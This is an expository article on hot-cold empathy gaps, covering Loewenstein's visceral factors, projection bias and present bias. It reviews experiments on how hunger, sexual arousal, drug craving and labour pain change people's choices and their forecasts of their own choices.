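# Hot-cold empathy gaps and preferences that depend on visceral states

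## What visceral states are and which effects must be kept apart

People who shop for groceries while hungry tend to buy more food than they would after a meal, and more than they want once the hunger has passed. Psychologists and economists call this mistake a hot-cold empathy gap, in which people in one bodily or emotional state underestimate how different their choices and feelings are in another. Researchers have reported the same mistake with sexual arousal, drug craving, pain, fear and embarrassment. It can affect any decision whose consequences come later, when the person's state may have changed, such as whether to plan on anaesthesia in childbirth or whether to try a cigarette.

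Read and van Leeuwen (1998) point out in *Predicting Hunger* that hungry shoppers buy things they will regret and leave behind things they will miss. More than one process can be involved. Hunger makes food more attractive at the time. Shoppers may also take that attraction as a guide to what they will want later. And they may buy a chocolate bar by the till, despite a settled plan to eat less sugar, simply because it is available at once. People often call all of these impulse or weakness, but they have different causes and call for different remedies. It is also an open question whether shoppers have one set of preferences, in which hunger counts as a circumstance like any other, or several drives that hunger, fear and other states switch on and off.

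### Visceral states, hot and cold

Most later work rests on the definition of "visceral factors" that George Loewenstein, a professor of economics and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, gave in *Out of Control* (1996). A visceral factor has a direct hedonic impact, meaning that it feels good or (more often) bad in itself, and it changes the relative desirability of different goods and actions. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant, makes eating more attractive, and alters the appeal of other activities, including sex. Anger is usually unpleasant and increases the taste for aggression. Loewenstein's list includes drive states such as hunger, thirst and sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain, and craving for a drug one is addicted to. He later applies the same definition to fatigue and depression. A good review can make a restaurant more attractive without making the reader feel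 much, so it falls outside the definition.

Loewenstein distinguished visceral factors from tastes. He argued that it is easy to say whether a person would be better off hungry or fed, with consumption held constant, but that whether the person would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question. Visceral factors rise and fall with outside circumstances, such as deprivation or the smell of food, and leave no permanent change in behaviour, whereas tastes change slowly through experience and reflection. He also attributed visceral factors to chemical regulation in the brain and tastes to stored information. He conceded that the two are not completely separate, since a liking for barbecued chicken helps to explain why the smell of charcoal and grease makes someone hungry, and the hunger and the meal then strengthen the liking.

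A person who strongly feels a given visceral state is in a hot state, and a person who does not feel it is in a cold one. The introduction to Social Science Space's interview *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022) describes the cold condition as one in which emotions are absent and physical needs are met. Each label applies to a particular state, so someone can be hot with respect to hunger and cold with respect to fear. Hot and cold are also the ends of a range. A slightly sleepy person may sensibly leave work early, a sleepier one stays in bed despite a firm intention to get up, and at the far end people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

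### State at choice and state at consumption

To describe tastes that move with the body, economists use a state-dependent utility function, written u(c,s). Here c is what the person consumes and s is the state the person is in while consuming it. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), read both terms broadly. Consumption covers any experience that matters to well-being, including owning a mug or living with kidney dialysis, and the state can be a passing mood or an addiction that past consumption has built up. (Loewenstein's 1996 article had already placed visceral factors inside a utility function.)

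Some invented numbers show how the notation works. Suppose that a shopper can have a pizza, a bowl of fruit or nothing.

| | Utility when hungry | Utility when full |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 10 | 1 |
| Fruit | 4 | 3 |
| Nothing | −5 | 0 |

The table shows both of Loewenstein's features. In the bottom row the shopper eats nothing in either state, and being hungry is still five units worse than being full, which is hunger's direct hedonic impact. The upper rows show the change in relative desirability, since the hungry shopper prefers pizza to fruit and the full shopper prefers fruit to pizza. This is a preference reversal, a choice of A over B in one condition and of B over A in another. The reversal is not irrational, because the same table generates both choices.

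A shopper can choose the wrong food when the choice and the meal come at different times. Suppose the shopper is in the supermarket at six in the evening, hungry, choosing something to eat the next day straight after lunch, when they will be full. How good the food will be depends only on the state at consumption, so the shopper should use the "full" column and buy fruit, worth 3. A shopper who uses the "hungry" column buys pizza, which will be worth only 1. Similarly, a full shopper who buys for a hungry evening but uses the "full" column takes home fruit, worth 4, when pizza would have been worth 10.

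### Present choice, misprediction and temptation

When people eat because they are hungry, or take a painkiller because they are in pain, a visceral state has changed what they choose now. This need not involve any error. Loewenstein remarks that rational choice *requires* people to take such states into account. Strong states may also distort present choice, so that people act against what they themselves regard as their interest. This distortion occurs at the moment of action, and it can affect even people who predicted it exactly.

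Misprediction is an error about one's preferences at another moment, when one's visceral state may differ. A shopper mispredicts if she assumes her preferences then will be the same as now, or if she expects them to change but underestimates how much. Loewenstein and colleagues based their model of projection bias on the second kind of error. Misprediction can do harm even if every choice is sensible given the forecast behind it.

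The remaining effect requires neither a change of state nor a bad forecast. Many people give extra weight to whatever they can have at once, and this is the immediacy effect. A common formula for it values a stream of utilities u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, seen from the present, as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Ordinary discounting, δ, shrinks utility by the same proportion for each further period of delay. When β is below 1, it reduces the value of everything that is not immediate. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate the consequences of β with a "virtue" that yields 25 in the first period and 200 in the second, and a "vice" that yields 100 in each, setting β at 0.5 and δ at 1. If consumption begins now, the virtue is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the vice 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so the person chooses the vice. If consumption begins one period later, β applies to all of it, so the virtue is worth 0.5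 × 225 = 112.5 and the vice 0.5 × 200 = 100. The person therefore plans to choose the virtue but chooses the vice when the time comes.

The 25, 200, 100 and 100 stay the same throughout. Nobody has become hungrier, and the person may have known all four numbers from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a saver who always means to put money aside for retirement but, as each chance to save approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when people abandon such plans. In his model, people who are free to reconsider will in general stick to their plans only if they discount all future dates at one constant rate. Otherwise they abandon the plan even when they have correctly predicted their future desires, so Strotz's problem is distinct from misprediction.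 Loewenstein and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a person whose true preferences favour the present can be fully aware of this, whereas it would make little sense to suppose that people are fully aware of an inconsistency that comes entirely from their own mistaken forecasts.

The effects can be hard to separate in practice because nearness often arouses appetite. Loewenstein thinks this explains much of what others attribute to time alone. He argues that a general preference for the present cannot explain why people are more impulsive about food, sex and drugs than about other goods, or why bakeries profit from venting the smell of cookies into a shopping mall. On his account, a short delay leads to impulsive choice only when it arouses a visceral state. Even if he is right, the definitions can be kept separate, because a researcher can vary either hunger or the delay while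 holding the other fixed. Read and van Leeuwen's experiment with office workers' snacks allowed both comparisons.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

Writers on self-control often cite an episode in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses is about to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures men to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he plugs his companions' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to add more rope if he begs to be released. Strotz took his epigraph from this scene, and Schelling (1980) opened with it.

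Ulysses undergoes a preference reversal. Before the song he prefers to sail on, and during it he would rather steer for the meadow. But he has no empathy gap about his choices, because he has foreseen the reversal, including that he will beg to be released. He responds with what Strotz calls precommitment, which means removing options from one's future self. Strotz's other strategy for people who recognise their inconsistency is to pick the best plan that they will actually follow, and a captain without rope might do this by taking another route. A Ulysses with an empathy gap would stand on deck unbound, sure that he could listen for a while and sail on. His ship would turn towards the rocks just as the ship of a captain who had foreseen everything but found no rope would, so an observer on shore could not tell the two men apart without knowing what each had expected beforehand.

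Eating before going to the supermarket is an everyday counterpart of the rope. Loewenstein and colleagues allow that people may know they overbuy when hungry and still overbuy on each particular trip, so a rule such as "eat first" can protect shoppers even if their forecasts have not improved. Loewenstein is pessimistic that forecasts will improve. He told Social Science Space that "it just seems we don't learn about this," however often our states fluctuate.

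Taking precautions against one's own future behaviour does not prove perfect foresight either. Loewenstein considers people who put the alarm clock across the bedroom so that they will have to get up. They have predicted their *behaviour* correctly, but they may find the precaution easy to take precisely because they have little sense tonight of how miserable they will feel tomorrow. He suspects the same of alcoholics who take antabuse, a drug that makes drinking unbearable. People can be right about what they will do in a hot state and wrong about how it will feel. The term "empathy gap" covers both kinds of error.

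A study of childbirth that Loewenstein discusses shows how easily these effects can be confused. In 1984 Christensen-Szalanski reported asking pregnant women for a non-binding decision about anaesthesia. Most wanted to do without it, and most then changed their minds after labour began and the pain started. Christensen-Szalanski attributed this to discounting of the future. Loewenstein replied that discounting would have led at least some women to switch as labour approached, but none did so before it began. Women who had given birth before also reversed their decisions. These results are fair evidence that pain, rather than the nearness of labour, changed the women's decisions. They are weaker evidence of misprediction, because the women stated what they wanted, not what they expected to do. Some may have foreseen that they would ask for relief and hoped not to.

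### Kinds of empathy gap

Empathy gaps can be sorted by direction. In a cold-to-hot gap, a person who is not in a visceral state underestimates its power. For example, people say after a huge dinner that they will skip breakfast, then eat their usual breakfast in the morning. In a hot-to-cold gap, a person in the state fails to see how much will change when it subsides, as when very hungry diners order more than they can eat. In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) find fewer demonstrations of hot-to-cold gaps than of cold-to-hot gaps. They suspect that researchers have favoured cold-to-hot gaps because these bear on addiction, sexual behaviour and similar problems. Read and van Leeuwen add that people spend little time in hot states and seldom make decisions about the future while in them.

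Gaps also differ in their target, the person whose choices or feelings someone is judging. The dinner guest who swears off breakfast is wrong about his own future, but people can also be wrong about their own past. Irena Scherbakowa, who had interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror, told Loewenstein about people who had betrayed friends or confessed to invented crimes after interrogators made them stand in one position for hours or kept them from sleeping. Years later, she thought, the memory may have haunted them more because they could no longer understand why such seemingly mild methods had broken them. This is only an interviewer's impression, passed on in conversation, but it illustrates what a gap about one's own past would be like.

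Van Boven and Loewenstein tested for empathy gaps towards other people by surveying visitors to a campus gym, at random, either before or after at least 20 minutes of hard exercise. Everyone read about three hikers lost without food or water. Before exercising, 57% thought thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers than hunger, compared with 88% of those who had just exercised and so were hot and thirsty. When asked how they themselves would feel in the hikers' place, 61% chose thirst before exercising and 92% after. The hikers were hypothetical, so the answers could not be checked against what real hikers felt. The researchers infer a gap because the two groups judged the same situation differently and could not both be accurate.

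The idea is much older than the experiments. Van Boven and colleagues open with Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that when our brother is on the rack and we are at ease, we cannot sense what he suffers and can only imagine what we would feel in his place. Smith also described a man at the height of passion breaking rules he had resolved to keep "in all his cool hours", a passage that Loewenstein quotes. Loewenstein treated one's past and future selves much as Smith had treated the brother. In his 1996 article, he described a lack of "intrapersonal empathy", meaning empathy within one person. By 1998 Read and van Leeuwen were writing of an "intrapersonal empathy gap" and, following Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto, comparing it to the difficulty of putting oneself in someone else's shoes. Philosophers have since taken up the term. In *Hot-cold empathy gaps and the grounds of authenticity*, Helton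 and Register begin with predictions about other people, which skew towards the predictor's own current visceral state, so that someone judging another person's hunger tends to rely partly on their own. They then extend the definition to people's predictions about their own behaviour at other times.

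## How hunger, arousal, craving and pain change choices made now

People can underestimate the influence of hunger or pain only if these states change what they choose. Researchers test this by comparing choices made in hot and cold states, either by the same people on different days or by separate groups. They want to know whether a state affects only choices about things that would relieve it, as when hunger makes food more attractive, or also choices about unrelated things such as money. Another question is whether the change is large enough to reverse a choice.

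### Hunger and waiting

Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 young adults on two mornings about nine days apart. In random order, participants came to one session having eaten within the previous two hours and to the other having fasted for ten hours. Each time, they chose repeatedly between a smaller reward now and a larger one after a delay of between an hour and a year. The larger reward was ten chocolate bars, £20 or 20 song downloads, all worth about the same. The rewards were hypothetical, but the researchers asked participants to choose as though they would receive them.

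From the choices the researchers estimated how fast each reward lost value with delay, using the formula

V = R / (1 + kD).

A reward's half-life is the delay at which it loses half its present value. It equals 1/k, where k is the discount rate per day, and a shorter half-life means less willingness to wait. The median half-life of chocolate was 35 days when people had eaten and 3 days when they had fasted. For money it fell from 90 days to 40, and for music from 40 days to 12.

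Skrynka and Vincent used food, money and music as rewards. They included music because, unlike money, which can buy food, it has no obvious way of relieving hunger. Using all three rewards let them compare six models of how hunger might affect discounting.

| Model | Food | Money | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | no change | no change | no change |
| In-domain only | steeper | no change | no change |
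| Monetary fungibility | steeper | steeper | no change |
| Negative spillover | steeper | shallower | shallower |
| Spillover | steeper | somewhat steeper | somewhat steeper |
| State only | steeper | equally steep rise | equally steep rise |

The spillover model fitted best. On a logarithmic scale, the change for money and music averaged about 25% of the change for food. Every other model scored at least 12 points worse on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A gap that large leaves a model with almost no support. The negative spillover model fitted the data most closely when its negative effect was zero, which makes it identical to the in-domain model.

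The 25% figure is rough. The median half-lives imply a larger share, about a third for money and nearly half for music, and Skrynka and Vincent acknowledge that they could not estimate either effect precisely from their data. The comparison also ranks the six models only against one another.

A shorter half-life for food need not mean that hunger makes people less patient. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022), in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, point out that deprivation may change how much people value a reward without changing their sensitivity to delay. The state-dependent function u(c,s) shows how this could work. A person who is hungry now will eat a chocolate bar that arrives now, but will probably be less hungry when next month's bar arrives. Suppose someone's half-life for chocolate is always 35 days, but hunger makes a bar eaten at once worth 1.84 times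 as much as usual. They would then value five bars now as much as ten bars in three days, and a researcher who looked at that choice would record a half-life of 3 days.

This explanation does not cover music, since hunger gives people no obvious reason to enjoy a song more today than next week. The spillover to music is therefore more surprising, and it matters more to the dispute over whether choices come from one utility function or separate drives.

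Other evidence on how deprivation affects patience is mixed. Skrynka and Vincent's was the only human experiment on food deprivation in Downey and colleagues' review, and the animal experiments had conflicting results. Rhesus monkeys on restricted food were less willing to wait for doses of the drug phencyclidine, which looks like spillover. Pigeons discounted delayed rewards equally steeply after 1 and 23 hours without food, and thirsty rats were, if anything, slightly more patient about water. Most of these experiments used fewer than 15 animals.

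Reviews of human studies find that hunger shifts different decisions in different directions. Orquin and Kurzban's *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making* (2016) covers 42 studies and finds no uniform effect. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* (2017) summarises the same evidence as showing that hungry people will work and pay more for food and less for other things, and that they discount delayed rewards more steeply. Hungry people may thus want a song less than usual and still be less willing to wait for it, because the price someone would pay for a song and the rate at which it loses value with delay are separate quantities. But Skrynka and Vincent also cite an experiment by Xu, Schwarz and Wyer (2015) in which hunger made people keener to acquire objects that were not food, so the direction of the effect on other goods is unsettled.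 *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, which compares hungry people with people who had just drunk a protein shake, reports effects that differ between choices about food, waiting and generosity, so one experiment on chocolate, money and songs is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Hunger and risk

In *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, de Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014) argued that hunger could improve decisions, although hot states are often thought to make people reckless as well as impatient. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. Two decks pay €100 a card, but their fines are so large that every ten cards lose €250 overall. The other two pay €50 a card with smaller fines, and every ten cards gain €250 overall. Thirty students fasted overnight and played either before or after breakfast.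 Over the last 60 of 100 draws, the hungry students took an average of 33.4 cards from the profitable decks, compared with 25.9 for the fed students.

In a second experiment, 50 women rated ten snacks either by how much they wanted them or by how expensive they seemed. Those who rated how much they wanted the snacks then drew 28.9 profitable cards on average, against 22.1 for the others. They were no hungrier, so this result concerns appetite rather than hunger. De Ridder and colleagues suggest that hunger and appetite both led people to rely on gut feeling, which helps when the odds are too complicated to work out, but they did not measure this reliance.

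The scores are also lower than the paper's title might suggest. Choosing decks at random would yield an average of 30 profitable cards out of 60. The hungry students did slightly better than that, and the women with an appetite did slightly worse. It might be just as accurate to say that the comparison groups played badly as that these two groups played well.

De Ridder and colleagues' third experiment, with 46 students, returned to waiting. For large sums of money, the hungry students had a median discount rate of 0.004 and the fed students 0.010, which correspond to half-lives of 250 and 100 days. Smaller sums showed no difference. Hunger also made no difference to a task in which people earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. The result for large sums contradicts Skrynka and Vincent's result for money. Skrynka and Vincent think the reason may be that de Ridder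 and colleagues compared different people, whereas they themselves tested each person twice. (They also describe the hungry students as discounting *food* less, but de Ridder and colleagues asked only about delayed money.)

Hunger's effect on risk taking may also depend on whether people are shown the odds or learn them from experience. In *Gambling on an empty stomach*, Van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2023) tested 32 people once after an overnight fast and once after a full breakfast. In one task, a display showed the odds and the amounts at stake. In the other, people had to learn by trial how many points each of four symbols gave. Two symbols averaged 65 points and two averaged 35, and within each pair one symbol's scores varied much more than the other's. After breakfast, people favoured the more variable symbol in the high-scoring pair and tended to avoid it in the low-scoring pair.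 Hunger weakened this pattern, mostly by reducing risk taking with the high-scoring pair, but did not change how much risk people took overall. When the display showed the odds, hunger had no detectable effect on their choices.

Hungry participants still recognised which symbols paid more on average, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. But when van Swieten and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices, they found that hungry participants were slower to learn how much each symbol's payoffs varied. Hunger may therefore have affected people's knowledge of the gambles as well as their preferences. The order of the tasks does not easily explain the result. Hunger made no difference in the task with displayed odds, even though everyone did that task first, when the groups differed most in hunger. Participants who had eaten breakfast grew hungrier as the session went on.

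Orquin, Christensen and Lagerkvist (2020), in *A meta-analytical and experimental examination of blood glucose effects on decision making*, combined results from 11 articles on risk, including those of de Ridder and colleagues. Low blood glucose slightly increased risk taking when the prize was food, with a correlation of about 0.14. It had no reliable effect when the prize was something else or when all the studies were combined. In their own gambling experiment, they gave people regular or sugar-free Sprite. The sugar-free group chose the riskier gamble 54% of the time and the sugar group 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drinks changed blood glucose but not reported hunger, so this experiment is better evidence about the effects of blood glucose than about the effects of feeling hungry.

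Orquin and colleagues explain the effect on food with the energy budget rule, from the study of foraging animals. An animal that is using more energy than it takes in may starve on a small, reliable supply of food, so its best chance of survival is to gamble on a large meal. The rule predicts nothing about money. Hunger also doesn't make people indifferent to danger. In another experiment, blood glucose did not change how much people would pay for snacks that carried a small risk of allergy.

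A short fast probably does not change people's choices by impairing their thinking in general. Christoph Bamberg and David Moreau's meta-analysis of 71 experiments with 3,484 participants found that people did about as well on cognitive tests when fasting, with a median fast of 12 hours (reported in HealthDay, *Cognitive Performance Remains Stable During Short-Term Fasting for Adults*, 2025).

### Sexual arousal

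The best-known experiment on sexual arousal is Ariely and Loewenstein's *The Heat of the Moment* (2006). Thirty-five male undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, used a laptop in private to answer questions about hypothetical situations on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). In the arousal sessions, they looked at erotic photographs and masturbated, and they could answer only while they rated their arousal at 75% or higher. Eleven men answered only in an unaroused state. The other 24 answered in both states, on different days, and the main results come from them.

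The questions came in three blocks. Arousal raised the ratings of nearly all 20 items in the block on the appeal of various sexual activities. It also raised stated willingness on all five items about dishonest or coercive ways of obtaining sex, by between 15 and 25 points. In the block on unsafe sex, the men's average answer on whether they would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history fell from 88 to 69, but their knowledge of the risks hardly changed. Agreement that withdrawal can still lead to pregnancy was 92 in both states, and agreement that a good friend can transmit an infection was 86 unaroused and 89 aroused. The average for the whole block did not change, but it means little because a high answer signalled caution on some questions and risk on others.

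Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that arousal changed how the men weighed the advantages and drawbacks of using a condom but did not change their general knowledge. The change was temporary. Twelve men answered while unaroused both before and after their arousal session, and those two sets of answers did not differ significantly.

Nobody observed how the men actually behaved. An unaroused man who says how he would behave when aroused is also making a prediction, so the difference between the aroused and unaroused answers may combine a real effect of arousal with a mistake in predicting it. Arousal might instead have made the men more candid. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that greater candour should have changed the answers to embarrassing questions most, but answers shifted about as much on questions that few people would be ashamed to answer.

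Imhoff and Schmidt (2014), in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, raise another possibility, which is that some of the aroused men may have clicked more or less at random because their task was harder. They had to switch between photographs, an arousal meter and the questions while keeping themselves aroused. Random clicking would have moved average answers towards the middle of the scale. The worry is reasonable, since on the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected an increase, the average was 36 in the unaroused state and 53 in the aroused state. The answers about unsafe sex count against it, though. Random clicking would also have pulled the answers about pregnancy and infection down towards 50, but they stayed near 90. Agreement that condoms reduce pleasure rose from 66 to 78, away from the middle.

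Imhoff and Schmidt tried to reproduce the effect in a laboratory, with women as well as men. In their first experiment, 84 students listened to either an erotic story or an account of someone's experiences with cats. They then answered questions about uncommon or risky sexual behaviour and about non-sexual behaviour that people usually avoid for fear of disapproval. In the second experiment, 86 students heard erotic or neutral stories that were more alike in length and structure. In both experiments, arousal raised scores on the sexual questions but not on the others, in both men and women. The difference between the two sets of questions is evidence against random clicking or a general loss of restraint as the explanation.

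The strength of the replication depends on which participants are included. Imhoff and Schmidt excluded people in the erotic condition who reported no arousal and people in the neutral condition who reported some, a total of 16 participants in the first experiment and 19 in the second. With these exclusions, both effects were clearly significant (p = .004 and p = .02). With everyone included, the first effect was just significant at the .05 level and the second was not significant (p = .11).

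The analyses that include everyone are more trustworthy. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable before they hear the stories. The exclusions removed people who are hard to arouse from one group and people who are easily aroused from the other, so those who remained could have answered differently even if the stories had no effect. But the stories were a weak stimulus. Average arousal in the first experiment reached only 32 out of 100, while Ariely and Loewenstein required at least 75, and mild arousal might well have a smaller effect.

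Results across the wider set of experiments are mixed. Imhoff and Schmidt note that Macapagal and colleagues (2011) and Ruiz-Díaz and colleagues (2012) also induced arousal in men and women and did not find clear overall effects. The direction of Ariely and Loewenstein's finding has held up better than its size. All the evidence on sexual risk and coercion in these two papers comes from what people say they would do.

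### Does a strong state narrow attention?

Ariely and Loewenstein describe arousal as producing "a kind of tunnel-vision" in which other goals fade, and they think other drive states work similarly. This could mean that the state makes people care less about everything else, or that it draws their attention to whatever would satisfy it. The men's answers about condoms fit the first reading, because the men knew the risks as well as before but gave them less weight. The answers do not show where the men's attention was.

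Piech, Pastorino and Zald tested the effect of hunger on attention more directly in a 2010 experiment. They showed people a rapid stream of pictures and asked them to spot a landscape turned on its side. People often miss such a target if a striking picture appears just before it. Hungry participants missed more targets after pictures of food, but not after romantic or neutral pictures, which suggested that hunger made food harder to ignore.

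Neal, Pepper and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues*, published their plans in advance and then repeated the experiment twice, with 29 people online and 28 in person. Participants took part once after fasting overnight and for six hours after waking, and once within an hour of lunch. Hunger did not make food pictures more distracting in either experiment. Neal and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Hardman and colleagues that also found no support for such an effect.

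They suggest that results on the task may depend more on how physically distinctive a picture looks than on how much people want what it shows. They also think the hunger people feel in laboratories may be too mild. Starvation or severe pain could still crowd out other thoughts, but experiments with missed meals give little reason to think that everyday hunger does.

### Craving

Giordano and colleagues (2002) studied craving in outpatients who had been dependent on opioids for an average of 12 years. The patients took buprenorphine, a drug that prevents withdrawal. As Downey and colleagues describe the experiment, the patients chose between smaller rewards sooner and larger rewards later, both two hours after a dose and five days after a dose, when it had worn off. They did this four times in each condition over eight weeks. In withdrawal, they discounted both delayed heroin and delayed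 money more steeply, at every amount the researchers tried.

Thirteen patients completed the study. Another 13 did not, because their urine samples showed opioid use or they failed to return after intake. The patients most affected by withdrawal may have been among those who did not finish, so the results could understate its effect. The results could also be misleading in other ways, but the sample is too small to tell.

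The results for money could reflect a spillover like hunger's effect on choices about money and songs, or they could arise because money can buy heroin, as the monetary fungibility model would predict. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to offer patients in withdrawal a reward that can't buy heroin, such as the song downloads Skrynka and Vincent used.

Smokers show a much weaker effect. Downey and colleagues found 11 human experiments on nicotine deprivation, most of which kept smokers from cigarettes for a day or less, and judged that any effect is probably small. Only four led researchers to conclude that deprivation increased discounting. In one of those the increase appeared in only some smokers, and in another it appeared for money but not for cigarettes. In one experiment by Mitchell (2004), 24 hours without smoking made people more likely to choose cigarettes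 now over money later, but did not change their choices between money now and money later. The participants had to stay in the laboratory for several more hours and could smoke only the cigarettes they won. When Yoon and colleagues paid smokers to abstain for days, their preference for immediate cigarettes fell. Wanting to quit, or being paid to, seems to have outweighed the craving. In both experiments the appeal of cigarettes changed, which can explain the results without a change in sensitivity to delay.

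Lack of sleep does not appear to make people impatient, even though it is unpleasant. Three studies in the review found no effect on discounting from a night without sleep or from four nights of six hours' sleep. Downey and colleagues suggest that discomfort may have to pass some threshold before it affects discounting. Opioid withdrawal causes vomiting, aches and chills, and is generally much worse than a day without cigarettes.

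*Imagined* states, by contrast, had large effects. In two further studies, each with more than a hundred heroin users, participants answered as though they were in withdrawal or had just taken heroin. They discounted delayed heroin far more steeply when imagining withdrawal, and the large effect sizes that Downey and colleagues report for opioids come from these studies. The answers may reflect what heroin users believe about withdrawal, perhaps from long experience, but they don't measure the effects of withdrawal itself. The evidence on those effects still comes only from Giordano and colleagues' 13 patients.

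### Pain in labour

Christensen-Szalanski's 1984 childbirth study examined pain so severe that few experimenters could ethically inflict it. The women still leaned towards avoiding anaesthesia in early labour, but their preferences shifted towards it in active labour. A month after the birth, they again leaned towards avoiding it.

The women's return to their earlier preference is evidence against the idea that they had simply learned that labour hurts more than they expected, because they should then have kept their new preference afterwards. The reversals among women who had given birth before are further evidence against it. But labour also brings exhaustion and fear, and doctors, midwives and partners may offer advice. The study had no comparison group that could separate these influences from the effect of pain. A woman may also return to her old preference because she has forgotten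 how bad the pain was, even if it was a good reason for the new one.

### Reversals and shifts in degree

Most of the experiments show only that a visceral state changed the average response. Such a shift reverses a person's preference only if they were close enough to indifference beforehand.

For a person with Skrynka and Vincent's median half-lives, ten chocolate bars in a week are worth 8.3 bars now after a meal and 3 after a fast. Hunger therefore reverses the choice if the immediate offer is between four and eight bars. Whether hungry or fed, the person would wait if offered two bars now and would take nine. Hunger has less effect on choices about money. The person values £20 in a week at about £18.60 now when fed and £17.00 when hungry, so hunger would reverse the choice if the immediate offer were £18, but few other choices about that £20.

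Ariely and Loewenstein's condom result is harder to classify. The average answer under arousal, 69, was still on the "yes" side of the scale. Every man might have become slightly less certain, or a few might have changed their minds completely while the rest did not change at all. The spread of answers more than doubled under arousal, which suggests that the men's answers did not all change by the same amount. In van Swieten and colleagues' experiment, hunger brought people closer to indifference between the steady and the variable symbols, so it weakened a preference without reversing it. De Ridder and colleagues tested different people in each state, so they could not observe whether anyone's preference reversed.

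The women in labour come closest to a true reversal, since the same people faced the same two options throughout.

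## How people predict their own choices from a different state

To learn whether people foresee how hunger or pain will change their choices, researchers must vary people's state when they choose separately from their state when they consume what they chose. They also need a way to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

One way to test whether current hunger affects people's predictions is to have hungry and sated people choose a snack for next Tuesday at five, when all of them will be hungry. If the groups are otherwise alike and the hungry group chooses more chocolate, their current hunger has affected a choice it is irrelevant to. This comparison doesn't show which group better predicted what it would want. Another way is to return on Tuesday and see what people take. This shows whether the forecasts were accurate, but a forecast can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to hunger, for instance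 because chocolate is harder to refuse when it is on the table. Read and van Leeuwen's experiment used both methods.

### Snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 people who worked in banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam, without telling them that they were in an experiment. The researchers said they would return in a week, at a stated time of day, to hand out the snacks, and each person chose in advance. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, paprika-flavoured crisps and *borrelnoten*, a Dutch snack of coated nuts.

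The researchers used the time of day to vary hunger. They treated people as sated right after lunch and as hungry in the late afternoon, and scheduled the return visit for one of the same two times. This made four groups of 50. The table shows the share of each group that chose an unhealthy snack for the following week.

| | Hungry next week | Sated next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
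| Sated now | 56% | 26% |

The paper's percentages and head counts differ by one person in each of two of these cells. The head counts give 44% rather than 42% for people who were hungry now and sated later, and 54% rather than 56% for people who were sated now and hungry later.

If people had predicted their tastes perfectly, the two rows would match, because only next week's hunger would matter. If they had ignored next week's hunger, the two columns would match. The actual figures fall between these two patterns.

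The empathy gaps appear when we compare people who would be in the same state next week. Among those who were going to be hungry, 78% of people who were already hungry chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who were sated, a cold-to-hot gap of 22 percentage points. Among those who were going to be sated, 42% of hungry people and 26% of sated people did so, a hot-to-cold gap of 16 points. (The head counts give gaps of 24 and 18 points.) The overall effect of present hunger was statistically significant, and Read and van Leeuwen found no sign that it differed between the two directions. But with only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference between the two gaps.

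Read and van Leeuwen confusingly give the sizes of the gaps as 30 and 36 percentage points. These figures measure how far people allowed for a change of state, so someone with no foresight would score zero. Sated people chose unhealthy snacks 30 points more often for a hungry afternoon than for a sated one, and hungry people's choices differed by 36 points between the same two afternoons. The two groups whose state would be the same next week differed by 52 points. If that is the full adjustment, sated people made about 58% of it and hungry people about 69%. In the projection bias model, the weight alpha is the share of the adjustment that people fail to make.

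People may use an advance choice to control what they eat as well as to predict what they will want. The researchers asked people to choose the snack they would want on the day, but the answer also determined what they were due to receive. A sated employee might have known that she would want a Snickers at five o'clock and chosen an apple to stop herself from having one. This could explain the gaps only if present hunger made people more indulgent towards their future selves, which is possible and can't be ruled out from the advance choices alone.

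### What people took a week later

When the researchers returned, they let everyone choose again. Some people felt they ought to take the snack they had originally picked. The researchers assured them that there was plenty of everything and denied knowing what anyone had chosen.

The switching rates in the paper imply that about 92% of the people who had been hungry on both occasions now took an unhealthy snack. The figure was 88% for those who went from sated to hungry, 82% for those who went from hungry to sated, and 70% for those who were sated both times. Almost all the switching was from fruit to unhealthy snacks. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched, compared with only about five of the 101 who had chosen something unhealthy.

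Read and van Leeuwen attribute part of this shift to an immediacy effect, in which people choose differently when they can eat the snack at once. Their evidence is that the shift also occurred in the two groups whose state was the same both times. People who were hungry both times could have predicted next week's appetite from their current one, yet their choices of unhealthy snacks rose from 78% to 92%. Among people who were sated both times, these choices rose from 26% to 70%, the largest rise of any group. Read and van Leeuwen compare the participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they demand restraint from their future selves that they will not practise now.

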